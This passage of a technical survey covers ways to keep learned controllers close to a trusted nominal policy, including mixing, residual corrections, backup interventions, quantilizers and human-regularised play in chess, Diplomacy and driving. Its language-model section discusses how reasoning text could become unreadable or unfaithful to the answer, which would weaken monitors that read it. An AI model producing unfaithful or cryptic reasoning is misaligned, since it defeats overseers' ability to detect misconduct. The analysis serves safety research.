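In the car-following test, the nominal controller was a crude rule that accelerates or brakes at fixed rates to keep the car well clear of the cars in front and behind. The learner had little data, only recordings from five cars cut into ten-second episodes. Over six runs, the best weight was about 5, and performance fell sharply at low weights. In the third test, on a simulated racing car, simple feedback controllers for steering, acceleration and braking could complete a lap, but slowly. Over five runs per weight, mixing did better than either the simple controllers or DDPG alone. The first two tests showed the same pattern when repeated with PPO and TRPO. On the racetrack, neither algorithm ever completed a lap on its own, so there was no baseline.

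These results support the claim that a workable controller steadies learning, although five or six runs give only a rough estimate of variance. They don't test the stability theorem beyond cart-pole, because the other two nominal controllers did not come from H∞ design. At the best weights, the network also contributed only 17–20% of the action.

When Cheng and colleagues trained the network directly on the squared-penalty loss, rewards were lower than with mixing and the variance remained high, even though the mixed action solves the squared-penalty problem exactly. A likely reason is that mixing restrains the machine from the first action, while a penalty works only through updates to the network. Those updates contain the noise that the designers want to suppress.

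A KL penalty itself steadies learning by changing how future states are valued. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically values a state by the highest estimate among its actions, which favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.54. Under a KL penalty with a nominal policy that chooses evenly among the ten, the penalised value V* averages at most 0.5 when λ = 1 and at most 0.05 when λ = 10. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites several earlier studies for the view that this softened value makes learning more stable when estimates contain errors.

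### Weights that depend on the state

A fixed λ restrains a well-trained network as much as an untrained one. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested a rule that relies more on the nominal controller wherever the network's predictions of value are poor. The program compares its estimate for one step with the reward that followed and its estimate for the next step:

δ = | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

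λ = λmax · (1 − exp(−C·δ))

With λmax = 10 and C = 1, a prediction error of 0.1 gives a λ of about 0.95, so the nominal controller supplies 49% of the action. An error of 2 raises λ to about 8.6 and the nominal controller's share to 90%. The program uses the previous step's error because the current error depends on a state the system has not yet reached. This rule gave the best racing results of any setting and had low variance in all three tests.

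The prediction error measures only whether successive estimates agree, and they can agree while being wrong. If the network overrates every action by 50 points and γ is 0.99, those mistakes almost cancel and leave an error of only 0.5, so the rule could rely on a network that is badly wrong.

A later method, RL-AR, learns the weight instead of calculating it from a formula. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, designed it for tasks such as drug dosing, where even the first attempt must not fail. Their nominal controller is a planner. It uses an approximate model to forecast several steps ahead, finds the best sequence of actions that respects the safety limits, carries out the first action and then plans again. The combined action is

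a = β(s)·a0 + (1 − β(s))·aθ

which corresponds to λ = β/(1 − β), so β = 0.99 means λ = 99. A second network supplies β(s). It starts close to 1 in every state, and training then changes it in whatever direction raises the estimated return of the combined action.

The designers expect β to fall mainly in familiar states, because these dominate the training data, but they acknowledge that the training objective does not explicitly measure familiarity. They also prove that the combined policy's return differs from the planner's by at most a constant multiplied by (1 − β) and by the difference between the two actions. The constant grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound shows what the difference in return depends on but does not usefully limit it.

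If the learner finds a unique best policy, the best β is 0. This removes the lasting bias of a fixed weight, but it also means that nothing keeps the learner near the nominal controller. RL-AR uses the nominal controller for safety during training and does not guarantee that the final controller will resemble it.

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR on four simulated systems: two models of a diabetic patient's blood glucose, a chemical reactor and a cart-pole. The table gives the number of failed episodes among the first 100, averaged over five runs. An episode failed if the system crossed a safety limit, such as a dangerous glucose level.

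| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner plus an unregularised learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| CPO (learning under a safety constraint) | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SEditor (learning to edit unsafe actions) | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

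The planner alone never failed either, so the safety came from the planner. RL-AR preserved that safety and, after training, clearly outperformed the planner. It matched SAC on the cart-pole and beat it on the other three systems. In a further test that varied the simulated patient's characteristics, failures occurred only when two of the parameters fell to about three eighths of their values in the planner's model. The planner's unsuitable actions caused every failure, and RL-AR recovered once the learner had adapted enough to correct those actions.

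### Penalising the need for a backup

The learner can also have full control until it proposes a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a method in which a trusted backup policy then takes over and the learner receives a penalty. The learner isn't penalised for departing from the backup policy in ways that don't trigger an intervention.

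The rule compares two estimates of the risk of eventually reaching an unsafe state. One assumes the machine takes the learner's proposed action and the backup controls it afterwards, and the other assumes the backup takes over at once. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold, the backup intervenes. Suppose the learner proposes swerving, which carries a 4% risk of a crash, the backup would brake, which carries a 1% risk, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. The backup then intervenes and brakes. On ice, where swerving might carry a 55% risk and braking 60%, the learner may swerve. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 2% would block both.

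For the learner, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1 and no chance of earning more. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on this modified task. With accurate risk estimates and a threshold of zero, the finished policy is almost as safe as the backup, even after the designers remove the backup. The extra risk is at most ε, the amount by which training falls short of the best score on the modified task. The policy's return is lower than that of any comparison policy by at most

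2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention 1% of the time, the rule costs at most 2 points. At 50% the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing.

Wagener and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot and two-legged runner. During training, it broke the safety limits far less often than three constrained learning methods, and orders of magnitude less often on the runner. One variant for the runner used a simple rule based on the predicted height of one body part. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. The researchers suspect that the rule blocked every action in some states, so the learner could not discover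 a safe alternative. Training without violations under a backup is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe without it.

Frequent interventions are also a warning sign. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) describes an earlier robot-arm controller whose safety shield activated up to about 70% of the time on arms with many joints. Its successor lets the learner adjust the baseline controller's settings instead of the forces on the joints, which keeps its choices within a range that is easier to check.

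### Adding a limited correction

*Residual reinforcement learning* keeps the nominal controller at full strength and adds a learned correction:

u = u0 + uθ

The idea of adding a learned correction to a fixed controller goes back to 1988 work on "feedback error learning", according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). Johannink, Bahl and colleagues presented an influential modern version in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018). Their robot arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. An ordinary controller can move the gripper to the right place, but contact and friction are hard to model, so a network learned how to nudge the blocks.

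With the blocks properly aligned, the ordinary controller and the combined one both succeeded in all 20 trials. With the blocks rotated by up to 20 degrees, the ordinary controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the combined one in 15. Training took about three hours on the real arm. The combined controller also learned faster and explored a narrower range of states than reinforcement learning alone.

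Nothing in this sum limits the correction. In another test, Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to the commands, and the network learned to cancel it. This is useful when the error is a fault, but the network can cancel the nominal controller's commands in the same way. In the table above, a planner that had no failures on its own had some once an unregularised correction was added.

The simplest remedy is to cap the correction at some size α. In the example of the gap between two cars, this replaces the term Cπ/(1+λ) with α. A cap of 0.4 m/s keeps the error within 0.6 metres whatever the reward, the same bound as mixing at λ = 4. The guarantee still depends on a nominal controller that corrects deviations. Without that correction, a car heading one degree off course drifts about 3.5 metres sideways in 200 metres of road, enough to change lanes.

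A cap can also make learning possible. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated robot tasks that give a reward only for success, such as inserting a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance. Large random corrections ruin nearly every attempt, so the learner never sees a success to learn from. The team capped each correction and applied corrections at only a few time steps at first, then gradually at all of them. On eight tasks, this raised two kinds of imitation-trained policy to near-perfect success, averaged over ten seeds. Uncapped corrections improved one kind on three of six tasks and did poorly with the other.

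Having a cap mattered more than its exact size. Values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 led to similar success rates on a chair-pushing task, though a very small α limited the final success rate and a very large one slowed learning. Yuan and colleagues also found that the capped controllers kept the smooth motion of the original policies, while policies from pure reinforcement learning moved jerkily.

In *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra combine a cap with a changing weight. Their simulated helicopter must connect its fuel probe to a funnel at the end of a hose trailing behind a tanker aircraft. The learned controller's share of the command varies between 10% and 90%, and rises as the probe approaches the funnel, because the airflow that the nominal controller ignores is strongest there. The average docking error was 0.25 metres,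 24% lower than with the nominal controller alone. The team attributes the system's stability to the cap. That argument is weaker here than for a plain sum, because at a 90% share the nominal position controller's corrections shrink to a tenth of their usual size.

This schedule gives the learner the most control where the nominal controller is weakest. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) similarly concentrates exploration where the base policy is uncertain. CORE-RL's rule uses only the learner's errors. In an unfamiliar situation both controllers may perform poorly, and a rule that checks only one of them can give control to the worse one.

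### Results on real robots

Most recent work on hardware starts from a policy trained on human demonstrations instead of an engineered controller. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained corrections to such a policy directly on a wheeled humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints and two five-fingered hands. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The success rate for picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a container rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, about 15 minutes of robot motion. The success rate for passing a package from one hand to the other and putting it down rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, about 76 minutes. The evaluators compared the old and new policies from identical starting positions without knowing which was which.

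Ankile and colleagues say the fixed base policy made success common enough for such a sparse reward to work. They also call it an "implicit safety constraint", because policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for real use. The robot also had force limits and collision checks, and a person reset the scene and judged the attempts. The hardware results compare performance before and after training, so they show that a robot can learn this way but don't measure how much separate training runs differ.

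The gains depend heavily on the base policy. *RFS* (2026) describes a related method that trains corrections for robot hands. When the base policy had learned only from real demonstrations, grasping success rose from 70% to 73% on familiar objects and from 35% to 50% on new ones, and picking and placing hardly improved. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of situations in the demonstrations. Policies trained first in simulation and then on a few real demonstrations improved much more.

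*Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026) uses an engineered nominal controller to slide a book into a shelf. The controller moves the book forward only when it lines up with the slot. This prevents the robot from forcing a crooked book into place, but the controller cannot respond to contact effects that don't show up in the book's position and angle. A network adds corrections within a fixed range, and training applies a small penalty to their squared size. The team deployed this design on a real robot.

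Trial and error on hardware remains expensive, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that designing rewards for it also takes a lot of work. *Res-HIL* (2026) relies less on unaided exploration because a person intervenes in states where the base policy fails, showing the learner which corrections to make.

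## Whether closeness makes behaviour understandable and predictable

The second claim for the penalty is that people who know the nominal policy can predict a learned controller that stays close to it. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. People understand the nominal policy.
2. When the distance is small, their predictions about the nominal policy also hold for the learned one.
3. The remaining differences are few enough to inspect.

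### What people know about the nominal policy

People can understand a controller by reading it or by watching it for a long time, and many industrial controllers allow both. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers had a *PID* structure. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the error accumulated over time and the rate at which the error is changing. An engineer can read off its three settings and work out how it will respond.

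The premise that closeness makes behaviour understandable and predictable is weaker when the nominal policy is a neural network, such as one trained to imitate human drivers. That network is no easier to interpret than the learned controller it restrains. People know how other drivers usually behave, so closeness to the network helps them only as far as the network drives like a person.

### From a small distance to a reliable forecast

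For a single decision, Pinsker's inequality limits how much harder the learned policy can be to predict than π0. If the learned policy is KL nats from π0, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. If an operator's forecasts are right 95% of the time for π0, the same forecasts are then right at least 85% of the time for the learned policy. With the noise level used earlier, a car is 0.02 nats from the 30-metre rule if it accelerates 0.1 m/s² harder than the rule specifies.

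This assurance soon disappears over a journey because the divergences add up. After 100 such decisions, which take ten seconds, the total is 2 nats, the limit reaches 1, and the inequality rules nothing out. To keep the limit at 0.1 throughout, the car's acceleration could differ from the rule's by only 0.01 m/s². An extra 0.1 m/s², left uncorrected for those ten seconds, would also put the car 5 metres from where it would otherwise have been.

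A penalty doesn't guarantee a small distance either. Since π0 incurs no penalty, a policy that beats it on the penalised objective must exceed its return by at least λ times the divergence between them. If the return can rise by at most 1, the divergence can be as large as 1/λ. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of this form for a game-playing algorithm. At λ = 0.1, the divergence can reach 10 nats, enough for a policy that always chooses an action π0 takes once in 22,000 times. Operators therefore need to know the measured divergence as well as the penalty weight.

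Even a small average divergence can mislead people who use the nominal policy to predict what the car will do. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one decision out of a thousand. In that state, the nominal policy brakes with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01, while the learned policy always accelerates. The divergence there is ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats. If the two policies agree everywhere else, the average is 0.0046 nats per decision. A harmless car that always accelerates 0.05 m/s² harder than the rule has the same average. Forecasts based on the nominal policy are right almost 99.9% as often as they would be if the car followed that policy, but they fail when the car is about to hit the one in front.

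The penalty for each of these departures is 4.61λ, but an operator who sees only the mean won't notice them. Engineers can find them by listing the states with the largest divergences. A program can make this list without knowing which policy is right, because it only has to compare the two policies' probabilities in each state. In this example, the list would grow by 36 entries per hour of driving at ten decisions a second, but one sentence would describe them all. If the departures were spread over hundreds of unrelated situations, reading the list might take as much work as studying a new controller. The list also omits any situation that never came up in testing.

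### Corrective reinforcement learning

Nazari and colleagues developed *corrective reinforcement learning* with the people who must approve a new controller in mind. Practitioners hesitate to replace a familiar procedure with one a machine found, and a high score may not persuade them to run a large company on it. Nazari and colleagues also argue that many tasks need only a small correction. When an autopilot meets turbulence, for example, passengers want a smoother flight, but everyone still wants roughly the same route and arrival time.

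They call π0 the teacher and the learner the student. The student minimises its costs while keeping its KL divergence from the teacher below a cap, δ. The cap may well make managers more willing to adopt the new policy. But a manager can accept a small change without understanding either policy, so willingness to adopt is weak evidence of understanding.

Their most relevant device for inspection is *clipping*, which concentrates the disagreement in a few states. The program ranks the divergences in the states that the student has visited and reduces the largest ones to the value at a chosen percentile. Suppose eight of ten states have a divergence of 0.1 nats and the other two have 3 and 5. The average is 0.88 nats, well above a cap of 0.2. With clipping at the 80th percentile, the two large values count as 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.1, and the student may disagree completely in those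 two states. (Nazari and colleagues describe the percentile setting as the share of states in which the student may disagree. In their main experiments, however, 100 means no clipping and lower values allow more disagreement, so the share is 100 minus the setting.)

They tested the method in *GridWorld*, a simulated grid of squares on which the student has to reach a target. Each step cost 1 point and reaching the target earned 100. In each square, the teacher gave one action a probability of about 98%. Its advice led to the target along a winding route shaped like a square wave, although the quickest route was a straight line. Without clipping, the student's reward was still fluctuating after 5,000 rounds of training, a sign that the student was still choosing actions partly at random.

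With clipping at the 95th percentile, the student followed two of the teacher's detours and then went straight. At the 90th, it never settled on a fixed route. At the 80th and 85th, it followed one detour, and at the 70th and 75th, it went straight to the target. Most of these routes are easy to describe, which supports the idea of concentrating the differences. But exempting 25–30% of the states was enough for the student to abandon the teacher's plan, so a student can agree with the teacher in most states and still take a completely different route.

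A second teacher gave definite advice in only some squares and chose at random in the others. With this teacher, the student's results varied more, its average reward was slightly lower, and clipping did less to make its behaviour regular. Staying close to a policy that often acts at random makes the learned policy more random.

In another test, the student learned that it could jump over some walls for 2 points. Without a cap, its route was about 0.89 nats from the teacher's. With a cap of 0.3, it found a compromise about 0.23 nats away. Nazari and colleagues hope that further work will let this approach make learned controllers easier to interpret. They measured rewards and the randomness of the student's choices, but not whether anyone could interpret its behaviour.

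Their clipping also makes the hard case with the braking leader more likely. It penalises the student no more for a complete reversal in an exempt state than for a moderate disagreement, and the exempt states are by design those where the disagreement is largest. A designer who uses clipping to keep the list of differences short therefore has more reason to read every entry.

### A describable character

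The nominal policy need not be a working controller if people only want a short, accurate description of the learned one. In *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, Maree and Omlin (2022) gave agents on a 6 × 6 grid the same target mix of actions in every state: 60% straight ahead, 40% right turns and no left turns. An agent that only sampled from this mix would wander. The reward gave the agents the goal of reaching a destination, and the target mix gave them what Maree and Omlin call a character.

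In Maree and Omlin's plotted examples, the agent never turned left. It reached destinations on its left by making several right turns, and otherwise took the shortest route available. When they trained two agents together with opposite target mixes, one turned only right and the other only left. A non-expert can easily understand such a character, and Maree and Omlin plan to use the method for investment advice that suits a customer's spending personality.

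The description is less reliable than it looks from the plots. The penalty is λ times the mean squared difference between the agent's three action probabilities and the target mix, with λ = 2. In any one state, turning left with certainty gives a penalty of 2 × (1² + 0.6² + 0.4²)/3 = 1.01, and turning right with certainty gives 0.48. The penalty for a left turn is only about 0.5 points higher, so an agent that could gain more than that by turning left would have reason to do so. The squared penalty therefore supports only the description "prefers right turns". A reverse KL penalty would have guaranteed "never turns left", because the target mix gives left turns zero probability.

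### Controllers that people can read

A more direct route to understanding is to search only among controllers that people can read. Hein, Limmer and Runkler, who worked at Siemens, did this for the cart-pole task. They limited the learner either to short equations or to *fuzzy rules*, which are if–then statements that blend smoothly into one another. The learner first built a model of the machine from 10,000 recorded transitions and then used the model to score thousands of candidate controllers. One of the results was

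force = 6.98 · pole angle + 2 · angular velocity + cart position + 0.94 · cart velocity

The equation has the same form as the controller that the linear quadratic regulator, a classical design method, produced from the same data. It has no other terms, so an engineer can see directly that its form is familiar.

The table compares the best controllers of each type on the simulated machine. Lower penalties are better.

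| Controller | Readable | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | Yes | 2.69 |
| Short equation | Yes | 2.71 |
| Neural network tuned by a similar search | No | 2.83 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | Yes | 3.01 |
| PID controller | Yes | 3.04 |
| Planner that searches the learned model at every step | No | 4.20 |
| Neural network that estimates the value of each action | No | 5.4 |

Readability did not reduce performance here. The planner did best of all on the learned model, with a penalty of 1.25, but it exploited errors in that model and did much worse on the machine itself.

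Hein and colleagues define readability by the form of the controller and did not test it on people. Form can be a poor guide to how well people understand a controller. For a real cart-pole with cheap sensors, their method produced an equation that divides an earlier pole angle by the sum of 0.65 and an earlier angular velocity. Few people could say at a glance what that term is for, but a careful reader can see that the requested force becomes enormous when the angular velocity is near −0.65. The average distance from a trusted controller would not reveal this fault. The drawback is scale, since this machine had 50 possible inputs and a camera image has millions.

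### Penalising unpredictability itself

Designers can also penalise unpredictability without choosing any nominal policy. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, define it as the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next state when the present state is known. For a finite list of possible next states y, the uncertainty in state x is

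−Σ P(y|x) · ln P(y|x)

A machine scores 0 if it always moves from a given state to the same next state, and 0.69 nats if it moves to either of two states with equal probability. Training maximises the reward minus k times the long-run average of this score.

The probabilities depend on the policy, which makes them awkward to use as a reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace them with the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is also known, and prove that some deterministic policy minimises both the original quantity and its replacement. In practice, the learner trains a second network to predict the next state and receives a larger penalty in states where that network predicts poorly. The method therefore steers the machine away from parts of the world that are hard to predict as well as from erratic actions.

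In a simulated motorway test, cars trained in this way slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 0.1, their average speed was 5.11, compared with 5.62 under ordinary PPO, and their entropy rate was −1.43, compared with −0.88. (Entropy rates can be negative for continuous quantities.) Episodes also lasted longer, 28.6 steps instead of 24.4, and the cars collected more reward in total, though less per step.

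At a roundabout, the same objective had the opposite effect on speed. The cars drove through fast and at a constant speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and leaving it sooner reduced their exposure. Few operators would have guessed this from the instruction "be predictable". A low entropy rate means that a statistical model can forecast the machine's behaviour given enough observations. A new observer may still find the behaviour strange, since a bizarre route repeated identically every day has an entropy rate of zero. Unlike an entropy penalty, a familiar nominal policy gives people expectations before they have watched the learned controller.

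### Matching human moves

With a human reference policy, researchers can measure whether a policy stays familiar after training by comparing its choices with what people did in the same situations. They usually measure how often the policy's most probable move matches the person's. This is a proxy for whether people can predict the machine's next move, which is what operators care about.

Jacob and colleagues began with networks trained to predict human moves in chess and Go. The chess networks, called Maia, each learned from about 10 million online games by players of a particular strength. Before each move, a search program looked ahead along 50 lines of play, favouring moves that seemed to lead to good results or that the network considered likely. This kind of search approximately maximises the expected result minus a KL penalty for departing from the network's predictions. The table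 shows how often, in per cent, the most likely move matched the human one. The last column is for the weakest penalty tested.

| Players | Imitation alone | Best setting with search | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

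The standard errors are about 0.1 points. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation network and still matched people better than the network did. Jacob and colleagues didn't play these programs against people. The imitation network is a weak opponent, since the strongest Maia model plays hundreds of rating points below the players it copies.

A moderate departure from the nominal policy made the program play more like people, especially strong players, probably because strong players think ahead and the imitation network cannot. This complicates the idea that staying closer to the nominal policy makes behaviour more predictable. The penalty keeps the program close to an imitation of people rather than to people themselves, so the most human-like policy need not be the one with the largest penalty.

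The advantage of human-like play should be greater in a game that requires cooperation. In *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and submit their moves at the same time. They often need one another's support to advance, but in the "no-press" version they can't exchange messages, so each has to infer the others' intentions from their moves. Seven equally skilled players would each score 14.3% on average.

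Jacob and colleagues added an explicit penalty, λ·KL(π ‖ π0), to the search program for this game, using a network trained to imitate human players as π0. At λ = 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5% on score and 6% on matching human orders. Two earlier agents that learned by playing against themselves without such a penalty matched only 29% and 38% of human orders.

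*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to training as well as to search. Its agent, Diplodocus, treats each player as one of several types with different penalty weights, from those who stick closely to human habits to those who mostly pursue the best result. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play, even when their networks had started out imitating human players. The more heavily penalised of the two Diplodocus versions became a much stronger player while still predicting human moves well.

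The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Every game had one program and six people, who did not know which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, each over 50 games, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show it is better than the best people.

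Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. In the Diplomacy work, this is the closest thing to asking people about the behaviour itself, but it is still indirect evidence of predictability, since experts may prefer a strong ally to a transparent one. After the opening, Diplodocus also chose its own moves with a very small penalty weight, 0.0001, while assuming that other players' weights might be as high as 0.1. Much of its success may therefore come from predicting people well, which doesn't require people to be able to predict it.

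### Driving among people

Drivers must also coordinate with each other. Simulated cars that learn only by driving among copies of themselves can develop conventions that work in simulation but are dangerous around people, such as passing much closer than a human driver would expect. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from an imitation policy learned from 30 minutes of recorded driving.

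They then placed each controller in 10,000 new traffic scenes where every other vehicle followed its recorded human path.

| Controller | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 44% | 14% | 19% |
| Self-play, no penalty | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76% | 15% | 9% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions, and the penalised cars also reached their destinations more often. The unpenalised cars had difficulty mainly with drivers unlike themselves. They collided only 9% of the time when all the cars in a scene used the same controller, but on the training scenes, where a car's path crossed at least one other, they collided with recorded traffic in 40–65% of cases. The penalised cars' collision rate was only 5–8 percentage points higher with recorded traffic than among copies of themselves.

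The penalised cars also drove more like people. Their average displacement from the recorded human path was 0.54, compared with 1.32 without the penalty and 0.31 for the imitation policy. But a car can evidently stay close to the human path without often choosing the same actions. Out of 651 possible combinations of acceleration and steering, the penalised cars chose the human driver's exact combination in only 3% of decisions, and the imitation policy did so in less than 6%.

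During training, the rewards of the penalised and unpenalised cars rose in much the same way, while the unpenalised policy diverged further from human driving. An engineer who watched only the reward would not have noticed this divergence. The penalised cars also departed from the human data where it was poor. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time because of errors in the recordings, but the penalised cars left the road in only 2–4% of the training scenes. This is good for performance, but a forecast based on the imitation policy would often have been wrong where the data was poor.

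A faster simulator later allowed training on a much larger scale. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data used to train the imitation policy. In 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic, the controlled car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes without a penalty and in 0.7% with a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving. A large imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

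Collisions also became less severe. Without the penalty, 23% of the collisions that the car caused involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With the penalty, 2% did. Because there were also fewer collisions overall, severe ones fell from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes. This matters for the hard case described earlier because the penalty reduced rare, large failures as well as average ones.

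The penalised cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. On a standard measure of realism, they scored 0.725, compared with 0.680 without the penalty and 0.755 for the large imitation model. Their error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, mainly because the unpenalised cars drove much too fast. Driving more like humans also made their journeys longer, at 64 steps per episode instead of 38. The reward didn't count time, and the share of scenes that the cars completed without an accident hardly changed.

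With only 10 minutes of human data, the penalised car collided more often overall than the unpenalised one (3.9% against 2.7%), though it was at fault less often. Using more than 30 minutes of data did not improve the realism score, which Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the limited quality of the imitation policy. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

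Cornelisse and colleagues also describe a 2025 project by Chang and colleagues that produced human-like driving in a similar way. Its reference was a large imitation model trained on 500,000 scenes. The project's training included recorded pedestrians and cyclists, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the penalty. In Cornelisse and colleagues' own experiments, the learner controlled every road user during training, so the penalty was the only source of human behaviour.

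These driving results are good evidence that a penalty can preserve human conventions that the reward leaves out. They are weaker evidence that people would find the cars predictable, because recorded drivers cannot react, misjudge a gap or be surprised. The collisions mainly show whether the car could cope with human driving. Both driving projects also used the forward KL divergence, which doesn't forbid actions that human drivers never take. A direct test would be to show people a traffic scene, ask them what the car will do next, and compare their accuracy for penalised and unpenalised controllers, with separate results for the rare situations where the controllers differ most.

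### Readable reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers hope to supervise them by reading it. A KL penalty towards the original model should help keep this text readable, since the original model learned from human writing. How much it helps depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the best penalised policy keeps the original model's relative odds between a clear derivation and a garbled one that reach the same answer.

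A small reward for something else can change this. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, which cryptic notes earn and full sentences do not. The bonus multiplies the odds in favour of the notes by e^0.1, or about 1.1, at a penalty weight of 0.1, and by e^10, or about 22,000, at a weight of 0.001. A weak penalty could therefore let the reasoning become unreadable without anyone intending it. Training may not reach the best policy, so the text could be more or less readable than these odds imply.

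Readable reasoning also may not be a true account of how the model reached its answer. The penalty compares the probabilities of words, so a model can keep the penalty low by writing fluent reasoning that had little influence on the answer. The experiments on games and driving cannot show how large either problem is, because a chess move or a steering angle is the behaviour people want to predict, while written reasoning is only a report about behaviour. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with different penalty weights, then measuring how well people can follow each copy's reasoning and, separately, how often a monitor that reads the reasoning detects misconduct.

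## How far closeness limits harm when the reward is wrong

If the nominal policy rarely causes serious harm, a policy that stays close to it should rarely do so either, whatever the reward leaves out. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require listing the reward's mistakes in advance, but its strength depends on how distance is measured. Some measures limit how much more often any given disaster can happen. KL divergence does so only loosely, and a policy can stay within a modest KL limit while making a one-in-a-million disaster a regular event.

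### Quantilizers

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the clearest guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of what the nominal policy would do, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the nominal probabilities. In the earlier three-action example, the top tenth consists of tailgating (nominal probability 0.01) and closing up (0.09), so a 0.1-quantilizer closes up 90% of the time and tailgates 10% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer holds its gap 80% of the time, closes up 18% and tailgates 2%. The quantilizer always tailgates at q = 0.01 and is identical to the nominal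 policy at q = 1.

Under a quantilizer Q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0:

Q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π0(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ π0(a)·c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the nominal policy's. If the nominal policy causes £2 of unrecorded damage a day on average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most £20 a day on average. The proof makes no assumption about the proxy reward, so the limit would hold even if an enemy had designed that reward.

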